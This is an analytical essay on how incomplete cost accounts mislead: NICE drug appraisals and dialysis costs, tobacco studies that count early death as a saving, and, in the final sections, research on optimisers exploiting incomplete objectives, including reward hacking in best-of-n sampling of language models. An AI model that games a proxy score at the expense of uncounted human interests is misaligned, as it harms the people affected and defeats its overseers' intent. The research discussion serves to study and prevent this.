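Cinacalcet treats overactive parathyroid glands, a complication that almost everyone with kidney failure develops and that can weaken bones. NICE was considering it only for people on dialysis. The independent group that assessed the drug left the cost of dialysis out of its main analysis and estimated £61,890 per QALY. Including dialysis raised the estimate to £74,443. The manufacturer also left dialysis out and calculated £35,600.

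NICE's *Cinacalcet hydrochloride for the treatment of secondary hyperparathyroidism*, a briefing from May 2006, asked the committee whether to count dialysis, since the NHS implicitly accepted it despite its poor cost-effectiveness. The committee's decision, NICE's *Cinacalcet for the treatment of secondary hyperparathyroidism* (2007), doesn't answer the question and didn't need to, because the assessment group's cost-effectiveness ratio was too high either way. The committee rejected routine use but allowed the drug for patients with very high hormone levels that standard treatment had failed to control, if surgery was too risky for them. It expected the ratio to be lower in this group, whose quality of life and prognosis were especially poor, but gave no figure.

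Dialysis added about £12,600 to cinacalcet's cost per QALY. Since dialysis cost £15,643 a year, that implies roughly 0.8 added life-years for each QALY, which means much of the benefit must have come from better health. For a drug that only prolonged life, dialysis would have added at least £23,200 per QALY.

Whether an analyst includes the dialysis cost can depend on how the appraisal describes the illness. Dialysis is a related cost if the condition is kidney failure, but if the condition is overactive parathyroid glands, the analyst can class it as treatment for a separate illness the patients already had. Davis calls this a fairly arbitrary judgement and recommends counting every NHS cost that differs between the options.

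### Ways to avoid refusing a free drug

The simplest response is to leave out the cost of dialysis and keep the benefit. The free drug then costs nothing per QALY and passes. But the maker would have little reason to keep the drug free. At a threshold of £35,000, it could charge up to £21,000 for the 0.6 QALYs, and the NHS would pay £51,000 including dialysis, or £85,000 per QALY.

Leaving out the cost of dialysis also treats drugs that prevent dialysis differently from drugs that prolong it. *Cost-effectiveness of finerenone in chronic kidney disease associated with type 2 diabetes*, a Dutch study, found that finerenone saves money, largely because it reduces the risk of progressing to dialysis by 18%. Dialysis in the Netherlands costs between €77,566 and €105,833 per patient a year. Grima and colleagues' definition would let analysts count that saving, because finerenone changes who needs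 dialysis. It would also let them ignore the cost of dialysis when another drug prolongs it, even though a year of dialysis costs the health budget the same in both cases.

Davis offers a better justification for leaving out the cost of dialysis. People may value dialysis for reasons that QALYs don't measure, such as not wanting to abandon patients who would otherwise die. If nobody can quantify those reasons, the ratio without dialysis costs is a lower bound, because it assumes that those reasons justify the entire cost. The true figure for the free drug would then lie between £0 and £50,000 per QALY, which is too wide a range to settle the decision.

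Leaving out both the cost and the benefit of dialysis wouldn't help the patient, because without dialysis the drug would add almost no QALYs and would fail the test at any meaningful price. To do the same for pertuzumab, analysts would have to work out what it achieves without trastuzumab. Davis notes that this would take trials of each drug alone and of both together.

Another option is to give the added life more weight. The free drug would pass at a threshold of £35,000 if each QALY counted as at least 1.43, and at £25,000 if it counted as at least 2. NICE already multiplies QALYs by 1.2 or 1.7 for severe conditions, which would lower the free drug's ratio to £41,700 or £29,400 respectively. ABPI's *Reviewing implementation in practice of the NICE Health Technology Evaluation Manual* (2025), a survey by the British drug industry's trade association, found that committees gave the 1.7 weight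 in only about 6% of 100 appraisals.

Weighting is more consistent than dropping the cost, as long as the same weight applies to dialysis itself and to treatments for other people who are equally ill. It also lowers the most the maker can charge. With a weight of 1.7 and a threshold of £35,000, the NHS could pay up to £5,700 for the drug, compared with £21,000 if the cost were dropped. But the money still comes from other patients' care, so a health service needs a reason for the weight beyond wanting to approve this drug.

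The last option is to reconsider paying for the background care. The free drug comes to £50,000 per QALY only because dialysis costs that much. A health service that pays for a patient's dialysis this year, but refuses a free drug because it would lead to another year of dialysis, judges the same treatment in opposite ways. It could be consistent by withdrawing dialysis, which few people would accept, or by deciding openly that dialysis is worth £50,000 per QALY. The second decision would justify accepting the free drug, but not paying anything extra for it.

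Reconsidering the background care is more practical for cancer drugs because their prices can change. When NICE approved trastuzumab, the committee thought its ratio was below the manufacturer's estimate of £37,500. Davis concludes that a price so close to the threshold probably left little room for adding another life-extending drug. The NHS can't withdraw the older drug if the new one is licensed only for use with it, but it can ask for discounts on both. The makers of bevacizumab, a bowel cancer drug, offered a scheme that cut the cost of both their product and oxaliplatin, which patients take with it. Cheaper copies also become available when the older drug's patent expires.

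### What the rules say now

NICE's 2026 manual still excludes unrelated costs, but that rule would not have helped pertuzumab or vinflunine, because the expensive care in those cases treats the same cancer as the drug. Of the appraisals Davis examined, analysts might have used the rule only in the one for cinacalcet.

If a treatment prolongs the lives of people whose existing care is expensive or not cost-effective, the manual says the committee may also look at an analysis that leaves out the cost of that care. The committee must consider both analyses and ask, among other things, whether the expensive care is separate from direct consequences of the treatment, such as side effects, and whether a price agreement would solve the problem. For the free drug, the committee would see £50,000 per QALY with the cost of existing care and £0 without it, and the manual gives no formula for choosing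 between them.

Some analysts have used the adjustment more freely. *Cost effectiveness of difelikefalin*, an Italian study of a drug for itching in dialysis patients, subtracted the cost of dialysis during the extra time patients lived, citing NICE's recommendations as support. It argued that the ratio would otherwise penalise the drug for keeping people alive. However, NICE's paragraph on background care allows such an analysis only alongside the standard one.

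Other countries' rules differ on unrelated medical costs. Kearns compared 40 national and international guidelines in 2020, including NICE's. Analysts were supposed to include these costs under five of the guidelines and leave them out under 15. Two more called only for a consistent approach. The guidelines generally included little justification.

The Netherlands was one of the five. Its National Health Care Institute also provides a calculator that estimates unrelated costs by age, sex and time to death, which weakens the objection that analysts can't estimate them. In 1996, an influential US expert panel declined to recommend including unrelated costs, partly because economists disagreed, but a second panel later recommended including them.

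Portugal's new guide, by contrast, leaves future unrelated costs out of the standard analysis, as Soares, Perelman and colleagues (2026) report in *Revised methods guide for economic evaluation studies of health technologies in Portugal*. The working group drafted the guide in 2018 and consulted on it in 2019, so the 2026 article isn't evidence of a new trend. The exclusion covers only costs unrelated to the disease, so an analyst assessing a drug for kidney failure would still have to count dialysis. Portugal keeps its threshold secret and asks companies to calculate the price at which their drug would meet each of a range of possible thresholds, from €10,000 to €100,000 per QALY. If the opening example were in euros, the drug would have no positive price at any threshold up to €50,000.

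## Tobacco studies that count early death as a saving

The free drug for dialysis patients failed because each extra year of life cost the health service money. In studies of smoking, the same accounting makes early death a saving, and some studies also count the pensions that smokers don't live to collect. The best-known example is Arthur D. Little's *Public Finance Balance of Smoking in the Czech Republic* (2000), which the consulting firm wrote for the Czech arm of the tobacco company Philip Morris. The firm concluded that smoking left Czech public finances 5,815 million koruna, or roughly $150 million, better off in 1999.

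### The Czech balance, line by line

Philip Morris commissioned the study in response to the Czech health ministry's claim that smoking cost the state more than it brought in, according to CNN's *Morris study blasted* (2001). Arthur D. Little counted money going into and out of the national budget, municipal budgets and public health insurers.

| Item, 1999 | CZK million | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Excise tax, VAT and customs duty on tobacco | +19,523 | Transfer |
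| Tobacco companies' income tax | +747 | Transfer |
| Health care that smokers who died early didn't need | +968 | Resources |
| Pensions they didn't collect | +196 | Transfer |
| Places in homes for the elderly they didn't need | +28 | Resources |
| Treating smokers' illnesses | −11,422 | Resources |
| Treating illness from passive smoking | −1,142 | Resources |
| Sickness benefits | −1,667 | Transfer |
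| Income tax and contributions lost through early death | −1,367 | Transfer |
| Fires | −49 | Resources |
| Balance | +5,815 | |

The firm took some care not to overcount tax revenue. It counted only CZK 3,521 million of the 6,135 million in VAT that tobacco brought in, because people in a country without smokers would spend their cigarette money on other things and pay VAT on those. It also counted only about half of the tobacco companies' income tax, reasoning that the same capital would have earned taxable profits in another industry.

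To work out the medical costs, it multiplied spending on each disease by the share of cases that smoking causes:

share = P(RR − 1) / [P(RR − 1) + 1]

where P is the proportion of people who smoke and RR is how many times more likely smokers are to get the disease. If 37% of people smoke and smokers are three times as likely to get heart disease, smoking accounts for 0.74/1.74, or about 43%, of spending on it. Arthur D. Little used 42% for men and 32% for women.

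The pension figure looks wrong. The firm assumed that smoking killed 22,000 Czechs in 1999, of whom 14,740 were of pension age and lost 3.1 years each. According to Arthur D. Little, the state paid each pensioner CZK 5,724 a month, plus CZK 419 in health insurance. A year of those payments to all 14,740 comes to CZK 1,087 million, more than five times the saving in the table. The published figure makes sense only if someone used the monthly payment as if it were the yearly one. After discounting, the housing and lost-tax figures are both about 2.17 times a yearly amount, while the pension figure is about 2.17 times a monthly amount. Multiplying it by 12 gives a saving of about CZK 2,356 million and raises the balance to about 7,975 million, so the mistake worked against the client.

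Correcting the pension figures also turns early death from a net cost to the state into a net saving. In the published figures, early deaths saved the state CZK 1,193 million but lost it CZK 1,367 million in taxes and contributions, a net cost of CZK 174 million. After the correction, they save it almost CZK 2 billion on balance.

### Which change reverses the sign

The table below recalculates the published balance in several ways. It leaves the pension figure uncorrected except in the second row.

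| Change | Balance, CZK million |
|---|---|
| None | +5,815 |
| Pension figure multiplied by 12 | +7,975 |
| Savings from early death left out | +4,623 |
| Taxes lost through early death also left out | +5,990 |
| Tobacco taxes left out | −14,455 |
| All transfers left out | −11,617 |
| Each lost year of life counted as a loss of CZK 100,000 | −5,691 |

The savings from early death caused the scandal, but leaving them out doesn't change the sign of the result, as Arthur D. Little also pointed out. The result depends on tobacco taxes, which bring in 17 times as much as the published savings from early death.

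For society as a whole, those taxes are a transfer from smokers to the state. Leaving them out while keeping the state's other transfers would be inconsistent, so the sixth row also leaves out pensions, sickness benefits and lost income tax. The remainder is mostly medical care, minus the care that dead smokers no longer need. It still omits the work that sick and dead smokers would have done.

*The lifetime costs of smoking and smoking cessation* (Rasmussen, 2006), a Danish thesis, gives one reason not to ignore transfers completely. Income taxes discourage people from working, and the Danish finance ministry estimates the resulting loss at about 20% of a project's net cash cost to the state. By that rule, replacing the Czech surplus with other taxes would cause a real economic loss of about CZK 1,160 million. This cost of ending smoking offsets only a tenth of the loss in the sixth row.

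The last row depends on the value assigned to a year of life. Arthur D. Little used 5.23 lost years per smoker when estimating health care savings, which gives about 115,000 lost years for the 22,000 deaths. Any value above CZK 50,500 a year, roughly $1,300, turns the published surplus into a deficit. With the pension correction, the threshold rises to CZK 69,300. An average Czech worker paid CZK 86,800 a year in income tax and contributions, so valuing a year of life at that amount would be more than enough to eliminate the surplus.

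*Critique of the Philip Morris study of the cost of smoking* reports that correcting one of the study's errors turns the gain into a loss to the state budget of at least $373 million a year. Leaving out tobacco taxes gives almost the same number, about $375 million at the July 2001 exchange rate. If that is the correction, it shows a loss to society but doesn't correct the budget figure, because the Czech treasury did collect those taxes.

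### Why Philip Morris apologised

The study became news in the United States in July 2001, and its figures were soon confused. *Controversial Philip Morris report*, Szantova's story for Radio Prague, said that smokers' deaths had saved the state $147 million, but that figure was the overall balance, most of it from taxes. CNN correctly put the savings from early death at $24 million to $30 million. SourceWatch's *Philip Morris Czech Report* describes a newspaper advertisement by an anti-smoking foundation that showed a corpse with a $1,227 price tag on its toe. The price matches the middle of CNN's range divided by 22,000 deaths.

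Philip Morris first defended the study as purely economic, and a spokesman told CNN that the company wasn't suggesting smoking benefited society. Arthur D. Little had similarly warned that its results could not show whether smoking was good or bad for the individual or for society. The firm left out smokers' private costs and treated loss of quality of life as outside its scope. It also left out 19 deaths in fires because their effect on public finances was too small to matter.

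Later that month the company apologised. The Los Angeles Times article *Philip Morris Apologizes for Smokers Report* quotes it as saying that funding and releasing the study showed "a complete and unacceptable disregard of basic human values". Its chief executive wrote to Senator Dianne Feinstein that everyone at the company was extremely sorry, and the company suspended a similar study in Slovakia. Carey's *Philip Morris apologises for controversial report on smoking* reports that the company also said commissioning the study was not just a mistake but wrong.

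The apology didn't withdraw any of the numbers, and the warning inside the study had done little to limit how people used them. The Czech company's director of corporate affairs told Radio Prague that the company had sent the study to members of parliament as part of a debate about cigarette taxes. The study estimated only what the treasury would receive, which isn't enough for a legislator to decide what the country should do about a tax.

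### Do smokers need more medical care over a lifetime?

The Czech study counted, for a single year, the cost of treating people who had smoked for decades and the future savings from people who had just died. Researchers have to track health spending over people's whole lives to find out whether smoking raises or lowers it.

*The health care costs of smoking* (Barendregt, Bonneux and van der Maas, 1997) estimated the cost of care in the Netherlands using three life tables, which show how many people in a group are still alive at each age. The tables covered smokers, non-smokers and the actual mixture of the two. At a given age, smokers' care cost up to 40% more than non-smokers'. But if nobody smoked, total costs would be 7% higher among men and 4% higher among women than in the mixed population, because more people would reach the ages when care is expensive.

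Survival figures that The Independent took from the study show how both results can be true. Out of 100 male non-smokers, 78 are alive at 70, compared with 57 out of 100 smokers. If each smoker costs the full 40% more, those 57 smokers cost about as much as 80 non-smokers, slightly more than the 78 still alive. At 80, 50 non-smokers are alive but only 21 smokers, who at the same rate cost about as much as 29 non-smokers. Lifetime care cost $72,700 for a man who smoked and $83,400 for one who didn't. For women, it cost $94,700 and $111,000.

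Barendregt and colleagues also estimated what would happen if every smoker quit at once. Spending would fall at first, because former smokers would get ill less often, and rise above its original level after 15 years as more of them grew old. They noted that quitting could still pay for itself, depending on the discount rate and the number of years analyzed. According to Rasmussen, smokers become the more expensive group at discount rates of 4.5% a year for men and 5.5% for women.

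In the Dutch figures, male non-smokers lived 7.3 years longer than smokers and cost $10,700 more, which is less than $1,500 for each extra year of life. For women it was about $2,700. A drug that added years of life at either price would easily pass any of the cost-effectiveness tests discussed so far.

Other researchers have found that smokers cost more. Hodgson's *Cigarette Smoking and Lifetime Medical Expenditures* (1992) combined American surveys of hospital, doctor and nursing-home use with death rates by smoking status to estimate costs from the age of 17. He discounted costs at 3% and used separate costs for people who survived each age band and people who died in it, because care is expensive near death. Lifetime costs were $35,914 for men who had ever smoked and $27,276 for men who never had, a difference of 32%. For women the difference was 24%. Smokers cost more up to the age of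 75 and less after it, but the later savings didn't offset the earlier costs. Needing more care while alive raised male smokers' lifetime costs by 43%, while dying earlier reduced them by only 5%.

Rasmussen found even larger differences using Danish health registers. At a 5% discount rate, lifetime health care costs were 66% higher for 35-year-old men who had ever smoked than for those who never had, and the difference for women was 74%. Without discounting, the differences were still 45% and 52%, so discounting can't fully explain them.

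The estimated cost of smoking depends heavily on which diseases the analyst attributes to it. Barendregt and colleagues counted heart disease, stroke, lung cancer, other cancers and chronic lung disease, and assumed that smokers and non-smokers of the same age spend the same on everything else. Rasmussen argues that this underestimates what smokers cost. When she limited smoking's effects in her own model to cancer, cardiovascular and respiratory disease, and didn't discount, the extra cost shrank to 2% for men and 7% for women. Leistikow and Martin (2000), in *Health care costs of smoking*, added diseases that disable people without usually killing them to the Dutch figures. They found that ending smoking would lower average national health spending over 50 years by 1% at a discount rate of 3%, and by 1.8% at 10%.

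The criticism is reasonable, but the Danish figures have a weakness in the other direction because they leave out the nursing and home care that local councils provide, which people who live longer are likely to need. The Dutch study included nursing homes and home help. Rasmussen also applied the extra risk of dying from "all other diseases" to the cost of treating those diseases, so anything else that makes smokers less healthy can show up as a cost of smoking.

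Hodgson faced that problem too. Darden and Kaestner (2022), in *Smoking, Selection, and Medical Care Expenditures*, point out that estimates of smoking's effect on yearly medical spending have compared smokers with people of the same age who never smoked, at a single point in time. The two groups also differ in income, education and drinking. In 1989, Willard Manning and colleagues tried to correct for this by comparing smokers with an imaginary "non-smoking smoker", who is like a smoker in other respects but never smoked. Hodgson reports that 87% of the extra medical cost remained after this correction.

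Not all newer studies contradict the Dutch result. *Lifetime Medical Costs of Obesity*, a 2008 simulation led by Pieter van Baal, followed groups of obese people, smokers and healthy-living people from age 20. Smokers had the lowest lifetime health costs and healthy-living people the highest, as Pacific Standard's *Cost of Smoking, Obesity More Personal than Public* reports. R Street Institute's *The surprising economic effects of smoking and quitting* converts the results to about $270,000 for a smoker and $345,000 for a healthy-living person.

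The evidence is fairly strong that smokers have higher health costs than nonsmokers of the same age, and that ending smoking would save money in the first years. Whether it would save money over whole lifetimes depends on the discount rate, the diseases included and how long-term care is counted. An agency that wants to stop people smoking doesn't need to promise that this will always reduce health spending, and it shouldn't make that promise.

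### Pensions and the cost of a pack

Pensions make the financial case for early death much stronger, because smokers pay contributions for most of their working lives and then collect for fewer years. In *The Social Security Cost of Smoking*, Shoven, Sundberg and Bunker (1989) examined this effect in US Social Security, using separate life tables for smokers and non-smokers. By their estimate, which Hodgson cites, a single male smoker on the median wage would receive almost $18,000 less than he paid in, and a non-smoker almost $3,400 more (in 1985 dollars). The "cost" in the title is the smoker's loss, which is an equal gain for the pension system, so the two cancel out for society.

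A government forecasting its budget can't ignore the money it saves when people die early. In 2012 the US Congressional Budget Office, which produces budget estimates for Congress, analysed a higher cigarette tax. It estimated that better health would reduce medical spending at first, but that people would live longer and the cost of supporting them in old age would eventually outweigh those savings.

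Manning and colleagues studied whether smokers pay for the costs they impose on others. They counted only external costs, which fall on people other than smokers and their families, including medical care, sick leave, pensions, life insurance and fires. At a discount rate of 5%, each pack of cigarettes cost other people 15 cents in 1986. With no discounting, smokers saved other people money. Smokers' medical costs come earlier than the pension savings from their early deaths, so a lower discount rate gives those savings more weight.

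W. Kip Viscusi updated the estimate in 1995 and added deaths from passive smoking. He found an external cost of 27 cents a pack at a 5% discount rate, and a net saving at 3% even without counting cigarette taxes. Reason magazine used his work to argue against a proposal to quintuple the federal cigarette tax, on the grounds that existing taxes more than covered what smokers cost society.

Whether that follows depends on what the tax is for. If its only purpose is to make smokers pay for harm to others, an external account is the right one. Economists who use it usually assume that smokers have already weighed the risk to themselves. That assumption is doubtful because American smokers born in the 1950s started, on average, at 15 or 16, according to Hodgson. An external account also depends heavily on the line between smokers and everyone else. Manning and colleagues valued the life of a person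 killed by passive smoking or a smoker's fire at $1.6 million, but left the smoker's own life out of the external total. In a post on The Incidental Economist about their own study, another researcher puts costs to a smoker's family in a separate "quasi-external" category. That study found that the external costs of a single year's 24-year-old smokers came to $35 billion over their lifetimes, although smokers themselves bore most of the total cost.

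Viscusi later estimated the cost to smokers themselves, which his external account had excluded. *The Mortality Cost to Smokers*, by Viscusi and Hersch, bases the value of a life on the extra pay people require to take dangerous jobs. It values the risk of early death at $222 a pack for men and $94 for women, in 2006 dollars and at a 3% discount rate. The figure falls below $25 at discount rates of 15% or more, which would describe a very impatient smoker. Even then, it could be dozens of times larger than the external costs economists had been debating.

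*Smoking and the Public Purse* (2017), published by the Institute of Economic Affairs, a London think tank, repeats the Czech exercise for Britain, with much larger savings from early death. It estimates that smoking leaves the government £14.7 billion a year better off. Tobacco duty brings in £9.5 billion, early deaths save £9.8 billion in pensions, health care and other benefits, and smoking costs the state £4.6 billion. Removing either the duty or the savings from early death reduces the surplus to about £5 billion, and removing both leaves a net cost of £4.6 billion.

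The institute attributes 96,045 deaths in 2015 to smoking, with an average of 13.3 years of life lost per death. Discounted at 3%, the rate the institute uses for the savings, the losses total about 1.04 million years. The surplus disappears if each of these years is valued at more than £14,100, well below the £25,000 at the bottom of NICE's range for a QALY. At £25,000 per QALY, the surplus would remain only if the lost years had an average quality of life below 0.57.

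The accounts give different answers largely because they count different things.

| Account | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Arthur D. Little, Czech Republic | State budget in 1999, including taxes and savings from early death | State gains CZK 5,815 million |
| Institute of Economic Affairs, UK | State budget, including duty, pensions and care | State gains £14.7 billion a year |
| Barendregt and colleagues, Netherlands | Lifetime health care, including long-term care, undiscounted | Smokers cost 13% (men) and 15% (women) less |
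| *Lifetime Medical Costs of Obesity*, Netherlands | Lifetime health care from age 20 | Smokers cost less than healthy-living people |
| Hodgson, US | Hospitals, doctors and nursing homes, discounted at 3% | Smokers cost 32% (men) and 24% (women) more |
| Rasmussen, Denmark | Hospitals, GPs and medicines, discounted at 5% | Smokers cost 66% (men) and 74% (women) more |
| Shoven and colleagues, US | State pension contributions and benefits | Single male smoker on the median wage loses almost $18,000 |
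| Manning and colleagues, US | Costs to people outside the smoker's family, discounted at 5% | Cost of 15 cents a pack |
| Viscusi, US | Similar external costs, plus passive smoking | Cost of 27 cents a pack at 5%; a saving at 3% |
| Viscusi and Hersch, US | The smoker's own risk of death, discounted at 3% | Cost of $222 (men) and $94 (women) a pack |

### A budget forecast is not a recommendation

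In her master's dissertation, Rasmussen estimated that smoking cost Denmark 7,400 million kroner in 1995 through medical care and lost production. A separate analysis of public cash flow in the same dissertation showed that the state gained between 3,900 million and 5,600 million kroner. The two results are compatible because the first leaves out transfers, while the second includes tobacco taxes as income.

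A finance ministry needs the second kind of figure. If smoking declines, it will collect less duty and pay more pensions, and its forecast will be wrong if it leaves out the pensions because the subject is distasteful. American states needed a similar figure when they sued tobacco companies to recover the cost of treating smokers. Time argued from the Philip Morris study that governments might be overcharging smokers for costs that don't exist. Who owes money to whom is a fair question, but the answer depends on the disputed medical estimates.

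It is a mistake to read a budget surplus as a measure of how well off people are. In the notation V(a), the switches for the Czech balance are on for taxes, treatment and pensions, and off for the years of life that smokers lose. The designers of a tobacco policy presumably care about those years, so the balance is a proxy objective for them. It is also lopsided in the same way as an analysis that counts the cost of a survivor's later care but not the benefit of surviving. The state saves on a pension only because the smoker has died, and the smoker would have lived on that money.

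A government that cared only about its budget balance would have reason to do more than keep cigarettes cheap. Eva Králíková, a Czech doctor who helps people stop smoking, told Radio Prague that by this logic the government might kill everyone on the day they retire. Going by the study's figures, such a government would protect its workers and neglect its pensioners. Each death before pension age cost the state about CZK 188,000 in lost taxes and contributions, while each death after it saved about CZK 160,000 in pensions, once the monthly error is corrected.

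Later sections consider objectives that block gains such as the savings from early death. Deleting those savings from the Czech account would have made the forecast less accurate and left a surplus of CZK 4,623 million, so anyone who treated the balance as a goal would still have favoured smoking. Counting the lost years of life corrects the recommendation and keeps the budget accurate. A full account of welfare would also include any pleasure people get from smoking, which Rasmussen lists among the effects a societal analysis should cover but leaves out of her own. If a year of life is valued at CZK 100,000, that pleasure would have to be worth more than CZK 11.5 billion a year, after subtracting what smokers pay for cigarettes, to restore the published Czech surplus. That figure does not count the pain of the illnesses that kill smokers.

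## Why optimisation enlarges the harm of an omission

The Czech tobacco balance ignored the years of life lost to smoking, but it compared only two situations, a country with smokers and a country without them. An optimiser with the same omission would search all the policies open to it for the highest balance. It would be more likely to find policies that score well because of the omission, and it would also move resources away from whatever the objective doesn't count.

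### Ten units and two goods

Suppose a planner has ten units to divide between two goods, giving x units to the first and y to the second, and the true value of a split is √x + √y. Each extra unit of a good adds less than the one before, so the even split is best, with a value of √5 + √5, or about 4.47.

Now suppose the objective counts only the first good. A committee choosing between splits of 4–6, 5–5 and 6–4 would pick 6–4, which is worth 4.45, or 0.5% less than the even split. An optimiser that can choose any split would put all ten units into the first good. That result is worth √10, or 3.16, which is 29% less than the even split.

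If the optimiser starts from a split of 2–8 and moves units across gradually, it does some good first.

| Split | Counted score (√x) | True value (√x + √y) |
|---|---|---|
| 2–8 | 1.41 | 4.24 |
| 5–5 | 2.24 | 4.47 |
| 8–2 | 2.83 | 4.24 |
| 10–0 | 3.16 | 3.16 |

The counted score keeps rising after the true value starts to fall, so the score can't be used to detect the fall. Most of the damage comes from losing the last two units of the second good, because no others remain.

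### When the loss has no limit

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove a general version of this result. They describe the world as a list of L attributes that people care about, s = (s₁, …, s_L), and make these assumptions:

- People's true utility, U(s), is continuous and rises whenever any attribute rises.
- Only states with C(s) ≤ 0 are possible. C is continuous and also rises with every attribute, so at the limit, more of one thing means less of another.
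- Each attribute i has a floor, bᵢ, below which it can't fall.
- The objective depends on only some of the attributes, and rises with each of those.
- The optimiser continues until it gets as close as possible to the highest score available.

If the world settles into a final state under these assumptions, every uncounted attribute ends up at its lowest possible value. If one were still above that value, the optimiser could lower it further and use the freed resources to raise its score.

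That isn't always a disaster. In the ten-unit example, the second good has a floor of zero, and the loss stops at 29%. The main theorem gives the conditions for an unlimited loss. Take any level of utility u, however low, any incomplete objective of this kind, and any attribute k that it leaves out. If the floor b_k is low enough, optimisation ends with U(s) ≤ u. This holds if and only if, for every u, the set

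{s : C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u}

is compact. Loosely, that means going far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or worse than u. Diminishing returns tend to produce this, because gains in the counted attributes eventually stop making up for losses in the others.

Their content recommender is a larger version of the ten-unit split. Its objective counts advertising revenue and engagement quality but not diversity or community well-being. It has 100 units of attention and screen space, and raising an attribute to s uses s² of them. The best allocation raises all four attributes to 5, for a total of 20. An optimiser that counts only the first two raises each of them to 7.07 and leaves the others at zero, for a total of 14.1.

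The recommender's loss is limited too. An attribute at zero uses no attention, so pushing it lower would free none. Strictly speaking, this means C does not always rise with every attribute, although Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell present the example as one that meets the theorem's conditions. The loss can be unlimited only if an uncounted attribute can keep getting worse and each further decline frees something the optimiser can use. Pollution might work this way for a factory that saves money on every extra tonne it releases.

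### Holding the rest constant, or revising the objective

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's simplest remedy is to make the optimiser keep every uncounted attribute as it was. Any gain in its score is then a real gain, provided the objective values the counted attributes correctly. They acknowledge that the remedy is hard to apply when the uncounted attributes are numerous and unknown. A NeurIPS reviewer of their paper objected that it may also be undesirable. If the objective omits the height of a growing tree, for example, the agent has to keep cutting the tree back. Designers who penalise side effects, a softer version of the same idea, also have to define what counts as a change.

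Another remedy is to let people revise the objective at regular intervals or switch the system off. Without further assumptions, they can't guarantee a better result than switching it off immediately, because the system might severely reduce an uncounted attribute for a tiny gain in a counted one. They can guarantee a better result if the system is efficient, meaning that it reduces uncounted attributes only when this helps the counted ones. Designers should then count the attributes with the highest "sensitivity", the extra utility from spending a little more of the limited resource on an attribute.

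In the ten-unit example, the first good has the higher sensitivity at 2–8, so the designers count it. At 5–5 the two sensitivities are equal, and the designers stop. This works if they check after every unit, but if the optimiser moves six units between checks, it reaches 8–2 and loses everything it gained. The guarantee therefore requires a limit on how fast the system changes the world.

Combining the two remedies does better still. In each round, the designers count the most and least sensitive attributes and hold the rest constant. In the model, this eventually leads to the best possible state.

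The same reviewer pointed out that designers need to know the true utility function to work out sensitivities, and that if they knew it, they could simply make it the objective. Designers only need to know the function near the current state, though, which is easier. Even this can be difficult, because people often don't realise how much they care about something until they've lost much of it.

### Searching for options with hidden costs

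An omission can also become more harmful without any gradual shift of resources. Suppose a system generates plans at random and carries out the one with the highest score. Ordinary plans score between 0 and 10 and do no uncounted harm. One in a thousand is a shortcut that scores 20 but does 100 units of harm that the objective leaves out, so its true value is −80.

| Plans generated | Chance of choosing a shortcut | Average score | Average true value |
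|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 5.0 | 4.9 |
| 10 | 1% | 9.2 | 8.2 |
| 100 | 10% | 10.9 | 1.3 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 16.3 | −46.9 |

A little search helps, because it usually finds a better ordinary plan. A lot of search finds the shortcut.

Developers of language models use a similar procedure called best-of-n sampling. The model writes n answers, a second model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare the result to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value. The more answers the system compares, the more likely it is to choose one whose score is far too high. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) describes the same rise and fall in performance, and attributes the fall to answers too rare in the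 scoring model's training data for it to score accurately.

Khalaf and colleagues prove that, for best-of-n and some related methods, true quality has at most one turning point as search increases. It may rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or move in one direction throughout. Their name for the theorem, "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", overstates the result, because true quality may also improve steadily. Their algorithm for finding the turning point needs a sample of answers with both proxy and true scores. A sample of 100 plans from the example above would contain no shortcut about 90% of the time, so the problem could easily go unnoticed.

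Search increases the harm here because the same shortcut produces both the high score and the hidden harm. If harm were unrelated to the score, the highest-scoring plan would be no more harmful on average than any other. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) studies how much this relationship matters by writing the score as the true value plus a gap. If both follow normal distributions and the true value varies more than the gap, selecting for higher scores keeps raising the true value. For example, if the true value has a variance of 4, the gap has a variance of 1 and the two are uncorrelated, options with extremely high scores have a true value of about 80% of their score.

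In another of their examples, very large gaps between the score and the true value are much more common than under a normal distribution, and the largest gaps tend to occur where the true value is low. Selecting for ever higher scores then drives the true value down to its minimum. So heavy search on an incomplete objective isn't always ruinous, but it is most dangerous when a few options get enormous scores by doing what the objective ignores.

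### How much would a safe objective have to specify?

Marklund and colleagues ask how much designers would have to tell a very capable agent to make its objective safe. In their model, designers have true preferences over outcomes. They give the agent a proxy objective, which also scores only outcomes, and fix it before the agent learns about its environment. The agent then learns exactly how the environment responds and picks the policy with the highest expected proxy score.

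Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe by comparing two kinds of ignorance. An agent that acts without knowing anything about the world or the designers' preferences is mostly harmless. For example, a humanoid robot with an untrained control network will probably fall over. They call the best result such an agent can achieve the "contemporary value", V₀. A superintelligent robot that perfectly maximises an arbitrary objective is much more dangerous, because it might rearrange the world into something unrecognisable. The best expected result from maximising an objective unrelated to the designers' preferences is the "primordial value", V̄. Performance is catastrophic if it falls below a safety threshold, V†, which lies between these two values.

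Their main theorem is that a safe proxy must contain at least this many bits of information about the designers' preferences:

(1/p) × D(V†, V̄ + σ̄/2)

Here σ̄ is the standard deviation of the true reward when the agent maximises the unrelated objective. D measures how far apart two probabilities are:

D(a, b) = a log₂(a/b) + (1 − a) log₂((1 − a)/(1 − b))

One factor grows as safe outcomes become rarer and harder to pick out. The other reflects that a safe outcome is useless if the agent can't reach it. Let p be the highest chance, across all outcomes, that a capable agent could bring about a particular outcome if it tried. Designers who don't know which outcomes will be possible need a list of roughly 1/p safe ones to fall back on.

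With V† at 0.5, V̄ + σ̄/2 at 0.01 and p at one in a billion, the minimum is about 2.3 billion bits, or 290 megabytes. That is a lot of feedback to collect from people, but far less than the millions or billions of terabytes that Marklund and colleagues arrive at by supposing that specifying a single outcome might take terabytes. For D to be that large, safe outcomes have to be an extremely small share of all possible ones.

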